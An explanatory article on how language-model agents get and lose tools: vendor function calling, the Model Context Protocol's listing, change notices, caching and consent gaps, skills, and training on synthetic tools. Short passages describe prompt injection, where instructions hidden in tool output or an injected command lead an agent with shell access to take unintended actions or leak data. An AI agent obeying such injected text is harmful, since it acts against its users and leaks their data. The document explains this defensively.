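# Tool use by language-model agents: how tools are added and changed without altering the model, and what this means for safety

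## How a language model is given a tool

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can explain how to book a meeting but cannot book one by itself. An agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to it. A tool is a function that this software can run for the model. Some tools read data, such as a flight timetable. Others compute something or change something in the outside world, for example by sending an email or editing a file.

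A language model's tools are programs outside the model. For each tool, the model is given a definition consisting of a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's inputs, their types and which are required. Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data. The definitions are part of the model's context, which is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Anyone who controls the definitions or the programs behind them can therefore add or remove an agent's abilities without retraining the model. This is convenient for developers, but it creates a safety problem because an agent's abilities may change after someone has tested or approved it.

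### The call loop

The large vendors document the procedure in much the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from the manual for the company's Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, both break it into five steps. An invented calendar tool shows what happens at each of them. Suppose a developer wants an agent to add events to a user's calendar and writes this definition:

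```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Creates an event in the user's calendar.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string",
                "description": "Format: YYYY-MM-DD HH:MM"},
      "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "duration_minutes"]
  }
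}
```

The agent's software first sends the model a request containing this definition and the user's message, "Book a budget review with Priya and Tom on 8 December 2026 at 10, for an hour." The model receives the definition as part of its ordinary text input. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's interface builds a system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) from a standard opening, the tool definitions and any instructions from the developer. OpenAI also inserts definitions into the system message, using a syntax its models were trained on, and bills the developer for them as input text.

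The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and values for its arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "input": {
    "title": "Budget review with Priya and Tom",
    "start": "2026-12-08 10:00",
    "duration_minutes": 60
  }
}
```

At this point the calendar has not changed, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it. The agent's software has to pick out the call, check it and execute it. Part of the check is whether the call matches the tool's schema. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, and recommends leaving it on. Without it, the match is only "best effort". A call can match the schema and still be wrong, for example if it gives a start time in 2027 instead of 2026. The software can also apply its own rules, such as showing the user the event and waiting for a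 click before continuing.

If the call passes, the software runs the calendar function with the three values. The vendor's servers run a few tools, such as web search, but Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers define and run themselves. The function returns a result, such as "Event created, 8 December 2026, 10:00 to 11:00", and the software sends the model a new request containing the definition, the user's message, the call and this result. The model may then answer the user or produce another call, in which case the software repeats the process. The loop stops when a response contains no call or when it reaches a limit.

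The software sends the tool definitions to the model with each request, so an edit to a definition can take effect on the next request, without a training run or a new release.

### Editing the calendar tool

Suppose the developer now adds one optional argument to the schema:

```json
"attendees": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {"type": "string"},
  "description": "Names from the user's contacts"
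}
```

The developer also adds a sentence to the description: "If other people are to take part, list them as attendees, and each will receive an invitation by email." The first definition left the model nowhere to put Priya and Tom except the title. Given the same request and the new definition, a competent model will produce a call containing `"attendees": ["Priya", "Tom"]`, and two emails go out. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, have not changed. Neither has the agent's code, as long as it fetches definitions from outside and passes the arguments to whichever function the call names.

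The new sentence also makes a new mistake possible. A user who asks for "an hour to prepare for Tom's review" probably does not want Tom to hear about it, and the model must infer this from the wording of the request and the description.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, describe a scenario built on a published tool for fetching share prices from Yahoo Finance. The tool's original description mentions that the caller may use "start and end" in place of a period, but it doesn't list them as arguments or give a date format. Asked about last March, an agent using the tool requests several years of prices. After the team switches to a version with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments in a stated format, the same model requests only the dates it needs. The scenario is an illustration, not a measurement. Hasan and colleagues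 use it to show that a tool description both specifies what the software does, as documentation would, and acts as a prompt that shapes the model's behaviour. Tidying up a tool description may therefore change what the agent does, whereas tidying up an ordinary program's documentation doesn't change how the program behaves.

### Four things that can change separately

The calendar edit changed the tool's definition. The developer also had to change the program behind it, since a program that ignores `attendees` sends no invitations. Either change can happen alone, as can a change to the program's permissions or to the model.

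A developer can change a tool's definition without changing the program. If the developer deletes the sentence about invitations but keeps the argument, the program still emails everyone on the list, but the model can no longer predict this from the definition.

A change to the program that leaves its definition untouched is harder to detect. A new version of the calendar program might, for example, copy every event to a second address. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only a tool's schema and result, never its implementation. Unless the copying leaves a trace in the result, the update doesn't change the model's context, and neither the model nor a person who reviews the definition would see a difference.

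The program's permissions come from the account or credentials it uses. The call in the example returns an error if the account has read-only access to the calendar, but an administrator's account might let the same program write to the calendars of a whole department. If an office expands an employee's access rights, the employee's agent may also be able to do more, even though no one has changed the agent.

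The model can change too. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) told developers that applications using the general name "gpt-4" would move automatically to a newer model two weeks later, while those that specified a dated version could keep it for the time being. OpenAI conceded that a new version may do worse at some tasks even when most of its scores improve. Models from one vendor also differ in how they treat the same tool definition. Anthropic warns that if a request leaves out a required argument, such as the length of the meeting, its small Haiku models may fill in a value, while the larger Opus model is more likely to ask the user.

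A test of an agent covers one combination of tool definition, program, permissions and model. People most often report the model's version, but that alone doesn't show which tool definition, program and permissions were tested.

### The action space

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take through its tools and permissions. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes action space from autonomy and goal complexity. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person's direction, which depends on the system's configuration. Goal complexity is how well the agent can break down and pursue a long task, which depends largely on the model and its memory. A weak model connected to a company's payment system has a more consequential action space than a very capable model whose only tool is a calculator.

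Stein also distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained one. `create_event` is narrow. Whatever the title and date, a successful call creates a calendar event and perhaps sends some invitations, so adding the tool gives an agent roughly one new ability. The `code_exec` tool in OpenAI's guide is described only as executing arbitrary Python code, so adding it lets an agent do anything a Python program can do from that machine. Depending on what the machine and its credentials allow, a call might create an event, delete all the events, read a folder of contracts or send a file to a stranger.

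The schema check is much less useful for `code_exec` than for the calendar tool. The software can reject a `create_event` call with a missing date or an unknown argument, but the input to `code_exec` is a string of text, so harmful and harmless programs both pass the check. A reviewer can also tell roughly what `create_event` is for from its schema, but learns almost nothing from "Executes arbitrary Python code" about what will happen.

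General-purpose tools also overlap with narrow ones. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login details, or a code execution tool with the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool blocks access only if the other two routes are also closed. Permissions therefore belong in the definition of the action space, since a browser that is not logged in to anything adds much less to it than one that is logged in to the user's bank.

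Developers can narrow a tool further by following OpenAI's advice not to have the model fill in arguments that the software already has. For example, if an earlier step has established which order a customer wants to return, the code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should not take one from the model. OpenAI gives this advice to improve accuracy, but it also shrinks the action space, because the model then cannot refund a different order.

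Stein judges that general-purpose tools that act, such as one that controls a computer's mouse, are the category that enlarges an agent's action space most. Stein adds that a large action space is not itself a harm. An agent with a code interpreter, for example, may only ever use it to draw charts.

### From service descriptions to a common protocol

The idea of adding a service by describing it in words predates today's agents. By 2019, the companies behind voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Assistant had to support a growing number of outside services. Most dialogue models worked from a fixed list of things a user might want, so adding a service required annotating new conversations and training the model again. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a schema-guided approach. Each service supplies a schema that lists its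 intents, such as reserving a table, and its slots, such as the date and the number of guests, with a short description of each. A single model, with no service-specific parameters, converts these descriptions into numerical representations and combines them with a representation of what the user has just said. It then predicts which intent is active and which values belong in which slots.

Rastogi and colleagues at Google also released a dataset to test whether this carries over to services outside the training data. According to *Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios* (2023), 77% of the turns in the test set involve at least one such service. The model identified the right intent in about 91% of user turns but got every slot right in only about 25%, and it did worse on unseen services than on seen ones. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this mainly to slot values that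 had not occurred in training. They also describe the model as robust when a service adds an intent or a slot. This follows from the design, but their results compare seen services with unseen ones, not old schemas with edited ones.

A later dataset, SGD-X, rewords each schema in five versions that move progressively further from the original. According to *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023), two of the best schema-guided models lost significant accuracy on it. These models were thus sensitive to the wording of descriptions before anyone was selling agents built on large language models.

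Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, matches an intent in the older systems to a tool, and the intent's required slots to the tool's required arguments. The formats are closely matched, but the models differ in how they produce the values. The 2019 model chose values from a list or copied them from the conversation, so it could select the wrong date but could not make one up. A present-day model writes its arguments freely, so it can make up a date.

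Toolformer, a system from Meta, took a different route and put the tools into the weights. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, began with a handful of written demonstrations for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar that returned the current date, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. They had GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls into ordinary web text, and they executed those calls. They then kept a call only if

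L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ is its error with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower, and τ is a threshold. A call was kept if its result made the rest of the text easier to predict. Schick and colleagues then trained the model further on the text with the kept calls in place. When the finished model produced the symbol that comes before a result, the software paused it, ran the tool and inserted the answer.

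This worked well for these tools. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the model beat the best GPT-J version without tools by between 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points, and it also outperformed the much larger GPT-3. But adding `create_event` would have required new demonstrations, new filtered examples and another round of training, rather than just an edit to some text. Some tools also had far fewer examples than others. At the same threshold, 60,974 examples remained after filtering for Wikipedia search and 994 for the calculator.

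OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June 2023. It had trained its models in the general skill of recognising when a function is needed and producing arguments that fit its schema, while developers supplied the functions in the request. Experiments are needed to show how well such training carries over to tools a model has never seen. Some models are still trained on specific tools, however. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including a command shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these schemas. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

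In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI also warned of an attack now known as prompt injection. It cited a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output contained instructions for the model to take unintended actions. OpenAI advised using only trusted tools and having the user confirm any step with real consequences, such as a purchase.

Function calling standardised tool calls only within one vendor's interface (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*). A company that wanted its calendar to work with several vendors' assistants still had to write a connector for each. Connecting N applications to M tools therefore took N × M connectors. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five applications and ten internal systems, which need fifty integrations, and says that such code often broke when the next model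 came out.

Two engineers at Anthropic, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, started work on this problem in the summer of 2024. Soria Parra says in Latent Space's interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025) that he was frustrated by copying material back and forth between Claude's desktop application and a code editor. They took the idea for their solution from the Language Server Protocol, which had already spared the makers of code editors from building separate support for every programming language. Anthropic's November 2024 announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, presented the resulting protocol (MCP) as a single open standard to replace custom connectors. Its creators stress that MCP extends AI applications, not the models themselves.

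Under a common protocol, each application and each tool needs one connector, so linking N applications to M tools takes N + M connectors instead of N × M. Schlapbach works this out for three applications and three tools, where the number falls from nine to six. In GitHub's example, it falls from fifty to fifteen. All fifty combinations of application and system are still possible, and nobody has to build each one separately, so a tool can end up in an agent whose developer has never heard of it.

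## How tools are published, found and changed: the protocol documents

MCP's maintainers publish the protocol as a dated specification. The version of 28 July 2026, in force in late 2026, assigns duties to three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. The server is the program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server.

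The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what it needs. A calendar server should therefore be unable to read the user's chat or look into a database server connected to the same host. The host also assembles the model's context, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. The maintainers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so most of the work of protecting the user falls to the host's developer.

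### Listing and calling tools

Suppose the calendar company now offers `create_event` through an MCP server. The client begins with a `tools/list` request, written in JSON-RPC, an older standard for asking another program to carry out an operation. (These examples omit a block of metadata that every request must carry.)

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server returns its definitions, here with most of the schema cut:

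```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "create_event",
      "description": "Creates an event in the user's calendar.",
      "inputSchema": {"type": "object"}
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The host converts the definitions to the format its model's vendor uses and adds them to the context, either all at once or, in hosts with tool search, as the model needs them. When the model produces a call, the client forwards it as a `tools/call` request:

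```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Budget review",
      "start": "2026-12-08 10:00",
      "duration_minutes": 60
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs its calendar function and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Event created."}],
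    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two ways a call can fail. If the server doesn't have the requested tool, it returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the tool exists but an argument is invalid, such as a date in the past, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so that it can try again. The server's developer controls the wording of this explanation, the tool's description and its ordinary results, all of which can enter the model's context.

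### Finding a server

A client sends the `server/discover` request to ask a server which protocol versions and features it supports. The request does not find servers, so the client must already have the server's address. Every server must implement the request, but clients may skip it and call `tools/list` directly. The reply may also contain an `instructions` field that advises the model on using the server well, which gives the server's operator another way to show text to the model. The server's name and version in the reply are self-reported, so the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) advises clients not to base security decisions on them.

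People mostly learn of MCP servers from a vendor's directory or a public registry, whose records usually omit the tool definitions. Agents have no standard way to find out which web domains offer one, according to an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard) on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft proposes a fixed address on each domain where an agent could look.

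### How a client learns that a tool has changed

A server's list of tools may change at any time. A client that wants to hear about this opens a long-lived connection with a `subscriptions/listen` request and sets `toolsListChanged` to true. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server first confirms which kinds of notice it will send, and may send only kinds that the client requested. When the list changes, the server should send this:

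```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"}
```

The notice doesn't identify the tool or describe the change. To find out what changed, the client has to request the whole list again and compare it with the old one, if it kept a copy. Whether rewording a description requires a notice is also unclear. The page on tools ties the notice to a change in "the list of available tools", while the page on subscriptions ties it to a change in the tools. A developer who edits one sentence of a description could reasonably conclude from the tools page that no notice is required.

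Clients that don't subscribe can go by the two caching fields in the list itself. The first, `ttlMs`, is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. If the client received the list at time t, it is fresh while

now < t + ttlMs

The example's value of 300,000 milliseconds is five minutes. If the client fetches the list at 10:00 and the company adds the `attendees` argument at 10:01, the model may go on reading the old definition until 10:05. If a change notice arrives sooner, the client should treat its copy as stale. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes `ttlMs` as a hint, not a guarantee that the list will stay the same. A client may also keep using an expired list if it fails to fetch a new one. A company that withdraws a dangerous tool therefore cannot count on the definition disappearing from every agent at once, and must also make the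 server refuse calls to the tool.

The second field, `cacheScope`, controls sharing. A gateway may store a "public" list and give it to any user, while a "private" list may be reused only for the same login. By default, the official Python toolkit sets `ttlMs` to zero and `cacheScope` to "private". Its guide, the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, lets each client decide whether to honour the fields.

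Tool lists can differ between users because a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. A security reviewer with a test account may never see the tools that an administrator's agent receives. But the specification forbids a server to vary its list by connection or as a side effect of earlier requests. This prevents servers that follow the rule from revealing extra tools halfway through a conversation, though a dishonest server can ignore it.

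### What the July 2026 revision changed

Until July 2026, a client had to open with a handshake in which it and the server exchanged versions and features. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. This was awkward for companies running a server on many machines, because either each request had to reach the machine that had started the session or all the machines had to share a store of sessions. The new revision removes the handshake and the session. Each request now contains what the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer.

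In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) says that each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The specification's *Overview* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires only the version and capabilities. It recommends that the client identify itself, but nobody verifies the name the client gives.

Some tools still need to keep information between calls. In the specification's shopping basket example, a call to `create_basket` returns an identifier, or handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model copies into the `basket_id` argument when it later calls `add_item`. The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary string. When the Model Context Protocol project presented the release candidate in May, it argued that handles often work better than hidden session data because the model can see them, reason about them and pass them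 from one tool to another.

It also means that the model can copy the wrong handle, or that an attacker who gets hold of the context can read the handle. The specification recommends, but does not require, safeguards for servers with and without logins. A server with logins should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. A server without logins should use handles that are hard to guess and that expire, because possession of the handle is the only proof of access. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, likewise warns developers that an identifier in a request does not prove that the caller may use it.

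The revision also changed how a server requests input during a call. The server now returns a result marked `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data. The release candidate's May example spelled the marker `inputRequired`. The final text requires clients to treat unknown markers as invalid, so software built to that example would fail at this step.

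Tool schemas may now use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, which allows alternatives, conditions and references. The calendar company could, for instance, require either an end time or a duration but not both, and software could then reject a call that gives both. A reference may point to a web address, and a client that fetched it automatically could be made to contact machines inside the user's private network, so the specification prohibits automatic fetching. It also recommends limiting a schema's depth or the time spent checking it, because a malicious schema could otherwise use the richer notation to tie up the client.

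Because these changes broke older software, the maintainers adopted a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, according to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes. The first deprecated features include Sampling, which let a server request text from the host's model, and Roots, which told a server which folders to work in. Both still work for now. The policy protects developers from sudden changes to the protocol, but it does not cover the tools, which a server's operator can rewrite or withdraw without notice.

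### Consent, trust and changed definitions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification follows an internet-standards convention in which "MUST" and "SHOULD" have special force only in capitals. "MUST" marks a requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. The project's overview page for the stateless version of the protocol states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so under this convention the sentence is not a formal requirement. The overview for the previous revision, of November 2025, has the same wording. Both pages state that the protocol cannot enforce this principle and recommend that developers build consent into their applications. The final text on tools also makes only a recommendation.

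| Duty | Falls on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access and clean up outputs | Server | Required |
| Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | Required |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Application | Recommended |
| Show which tools the model can use | Application | Recommended |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Client | Recommended |
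| Show the user a call's arguments before sending them | Client | Recommended |
| Notify subscribers that the tool list has changed | Server | Recommended |
| Ask the user to approve a changed definition | Nobody | No rule |

The capitalised rule on trust covers only annotations, which are optional labels that a server's developer uses to describe a tool's behaviour, for example as read-only. It doesn't mention the description field, which the model mainly relies on. The overview pages refer more broadly to "descriptions of tool behavior", but again in lower case. The page on tools also doesn't define a trusted server. Even a cautious host can't withhold every tool description, because the model needs some description of a tool to use it.

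Suppose a user approves `create_event` on Monday, and on Tuesday the company that provides it adds to its definition an argument and a sentence that cause invitations to go out. A host can fetch the new definition and place it in the model's context without telling the user, and this breaks no rule. Tool definitions have no version number, so a host's developer who wants fresh approval has to store the definition the user accepted and compare each new one with it. This would detect Tuesday's edit, but not a change to the tool's program that leaves the definition the same.

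Confirmation before each call makes up for some of this, because the user would see Priya and Tom among the arguments. But this works only if the host displays the arguments and the user reads them, and many agents run with no one watching. Under a draft extension for file transfers, which the Model Context Protocol's *Posts* describes in November 2026, the host asks the user before sending a file, or follows a policy set for the agent if no user is present. The specification's authorization rules are more detailed, but they govern who may call a server, not whether its tool descriptions are honest.

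### Skills

An agent can also gain abilities without any new tool definition. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, and its author may add scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, and the rest is free text.

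Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the context. At startup, the agent reads only each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). If a task seems to match a skill, the agent loads the rest of that skill's `SKILL.md`, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the scripts and other files only when the instructions require them.

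An office might write a `book-room` skill that tells the agent to run a script listing the free rooms, choose the smallest one that fits and then call `create_event`. The agent can now do something new, although its list of tools has not changed. It needs a tool that executes code to run the script, so a skill with scripts works by directing a general-purpose tool.

The format has an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, that lists tools the skill is pre-approved to use. For example, the entry `Bash(git:*)` covers commands to the version-control program git. Support for the field varies between agents, but in those that support it, the skill's author may have decided in advance which commands run without a permission prompt.

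The coding tools Cursor and VS Code were among the early adopters in December 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed within days (Willison, 2025). MCP servers can now supply skills too, through an extension that became final on 13 September 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Both client and server have to opt in. *Skills Over MCP explained*, from Arcade, a company that sells MCP gateways, describes the draft shortly before it became final. In that draft, the server lists every file with its size and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that the client can check what it downloads. An operator who changes a skill can publish a new digest with it, so the client will notice the change only if it has kept the old digest.

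Under the draft, a change to a skill on the server could reach every connected agent without reinstallation. OpenAI, which added support on 26 August 2026, instead copies a skill when the developer submits it, so later changes on the server do not reach users. Arcade considers this a defect because live updates were the extension's main attraction. The stored copy has a clear advantage for reviewers, though, because users get the text that the reviewer read. Arcade also reports that in early experiments by the extension's working group, agents often failed to activate the skills they had.

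### Tools that reach other interfaces

The specification's examples include a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs commands on a Google database. Its schema has two arguments, a region and a query, both plain strings. The definition therefore gives as little information about what a call will do as the definition of `code_exec` does.

A command shell with internet access lets an agent use online services without a dedicated tool for each one. Suppose the office's room-booking system has no MCP server but does have a web interface for programmers, with public documentation. The agent can read the documentation, write a suitable request and send it. In effect it has acquired a booking tool, although nobody wrote a definition and no client received a tool list or a change notice. If the booking company updates its documentation, the agent may behave differently the next time it reads the page.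 A host can still restrict the shell's network access and credentials, or show the user each command, but a check on tool definitions will find only the shell.

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote on its blog that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestrained shell access leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or was part of the host. In the project's view, MCP adds an easy way for users to combine tools from several servers, so the risk has to be judged for the whole session and not server by server.

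### Who runs the protocol and who uses it

Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Arcade. Its lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's two inventors, and Den Delimarsky, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*). Anyone may propose a change, and a group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter a release. From 2027, the Core Maintainers plan two releases a year, in March and September, with the next due on 30 March. In the last month before a release, they will accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and the whole group must vote on each one.

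The July announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic also counts more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and says millions of people use them every day. Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the July release. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month.

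These figures don't show how many hosts and servers have moved to the new revision. The main software kits supported it from the first day, but older servers still expect the handshake and may send lists without caching fields. A client should treat such a list as stale immediately. It then relies on change notices or its own rules to decide when to fetch the list again.

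## Training experiments: how models learn to use tools they have not seen

A host can fetch a new tool definition in seconds, but this helps only if the model can follow a definition written after its training. Toolformer could not, because its training covered five particular tools. Developers address this by varying the tools used in training. If every training example comes with different definitions, remembering one tool's name and arguments helps little with the next example, so the model does better by relying on the definitions in its context.

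Two projects from 2023, Gorilla and ToolLLM, moved training from a handful of tools to large catalogues of published programming interfaces. Gorilla gave the model documentation along with the request, and reported that the model could then follow documentation that had changed since training. According to *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), ToolLLM's data covered 16,464 interfaces from the online marketplace RapidAPI and about 469,000 calls. *ToolSpace* reused these data but had to remove the interfaces that were no longer available.

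Live services have other drawbacks for training. A model in training makes many wrong calls, which could cause unwanted changes to a real calendar. Repeated attempts at a task should also start from the same state, which a real service can seldom restore. Researchers therefore now generate most of the tools they use for training.

### Artificial tools by the thousand

Developers currently start by creating artificial tools, the programs and databases behind them, and tasks that require the tools. They then train the model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates transcripts in which a stronger model, the teacher, completes the tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Finally, the developers test the model on benchmarks built by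 other groups.

*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) followed this recipe on a large scale. A language model used public tool documentation and business requirements to design a database and write the code for each MCP server. Software then called the tools with ordinary and borderline arguments, compared the database before and after, and returned faulty servers for repair. This produced 8,172 working servers with 64,755 tools.

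A model also wrote 41,695 small tasks that a few calls can complete. The researchers combined these into 11,884 long tasks in which an early result, such as a customer's number, is used in a later call. The median long task has 20 steps. Automatic checks on the tools' results and the stored data test whether each step succeeded, so an agent can succeed without following the reference solution.

For fine-tuning, the teacher Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, worked through all the long tasks. When it failed a step, the software restored the state from just before that step and allowed up to three more tries, so a failure at step 15 did not waste the first fourteen. For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept 1,954 of 5,000 further tasks, namely those on which the automatic checks and a separate language-model judge largely agreed about the quality of trial attempts. The model being trained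 makes several attempts at each step from the same saved state, and each attempt i receives a score, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 if the attempt completes the step and 0 if it doesn't, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards within the group, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the step.

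Artificial tools can have bugs, and a model that calls a broken tool correctly is still penalised. Mao and colleagues used failed attempts to find and repair faults in the tools, tasks and checks. Three rounds of repair cut the share of calls that returned errors in the selected teacher transcripts from 1.76% to 0.96%. Models trained on the repaired material scored 3.65 to 5.25 percentage points higher on three benchmarks.

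The main results, in percent, cover the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the simulated customer-service conversations of τ²-Bench, and Claw-Eval, a test of autonomous agents:

| Model | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| WEFT-8B | 52.3 | 62.3 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
| WEFT-14B | 62.2 | 67.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.3 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
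| WEFT-35B-A3B | 63.4 | 74.3 | 64.0 |

The gains at 8 and 14 billion parameters are large, especially in customer service. At 35 billion, the WEFT model scores below Qwen's release on all three benchmarks. Mao and colleagues started from base models, which have not had the company's later training, so at this size their training method did not match the company's. The smaller models also became worse at simple requests. On BFCL's "live" set of single-turn requests, the score fell from 80.9% to 69.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 82.4% to 66.7% at 14 billion.

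It is less certain that these scores are for unseen tools, because Mao and colleagues report no check for overlap between their training tools and the benchmark tools. The nearly 65,000 training tools were built from public documentation and business requirements, so some of them probably resemble the benchmark tools closely.

### Starting from recorded calls

Dong and colleagues started with more than 200,000 recorded transcripts of agents using tools, many of them on real servers. They object to inventing a database first and then tools to fit it, because the arguments of such tools may not resemble those of real services. They used fixed rules to identify when one call depended on the call before it, for example because it used a value that the first had returned. The resulting map covers 2,042 tools in 804 environments, each of which is a group of related tools and any data they share.

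Software then took random walks through this map, executing each call and stepping back when one failed. A language model turned each successful walk into a request that mentions neither the tools nor their order. This produced 34,376 transcripts for fine-tuning, again with Kimi K3 as the teacher, and 653 tasks for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose these tasks because a 35-billion-parameter model had solved each only once or twice in sixteen attempts, which left room for improvement.

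Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.2. Fine-tuning alone raised the average for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, from 44.6 to 56.6, the same as Claude Opus 5's average in that comparison.

Both projects trained a version of Qwen3-8B and tested it on BFCL V4. The model scored 65.3% after fine-tuning on ToolSpace's data and 52.0% after fine-tuning on WEFT's, although WEFT has about thirty times as many tools. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them. The data sets differ in too many other ways to show what caused the gap, but one ToolSpace experiment suggests that using recorded executions to decide which calls belong together may have helped. When a language model made that decision instead, the 35-billion-parameter model's score on AutomationBench,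 a test of office workflows, fell from 45.8% to 37.8%.

Training on a wider range of environments also seems to help. The same model scored 9.2% on AutomationBench when trained on data from one sixteenth of the environments, and 33.8% when trained on data from one eighth. Dong and colleagues attribute this gain to the breadth of the data rather than its quantity, but they list only the model, the training settings and the evaluation as fixed, so the number of transcripts may also have grown.

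ToolSpace also tested whether the gains came from environments that resemble the benchmarks. Training on the most similar half of the environments and training on a random half gave results within 1.7 percentage points of each other on four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model learned something general, though a random half still contains about half of the most similar environments. To prevent leaks, ToolSpace removed any transcript that shared a task, a sequence of calls or a starting state with a benchmark, but kept those that shared only tools. Its environments include Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, which a benchmark of office work could easily use too. The scores therefore show that models can handle new tasks and new combinations of tools, but only partly show that they can handle new tools.

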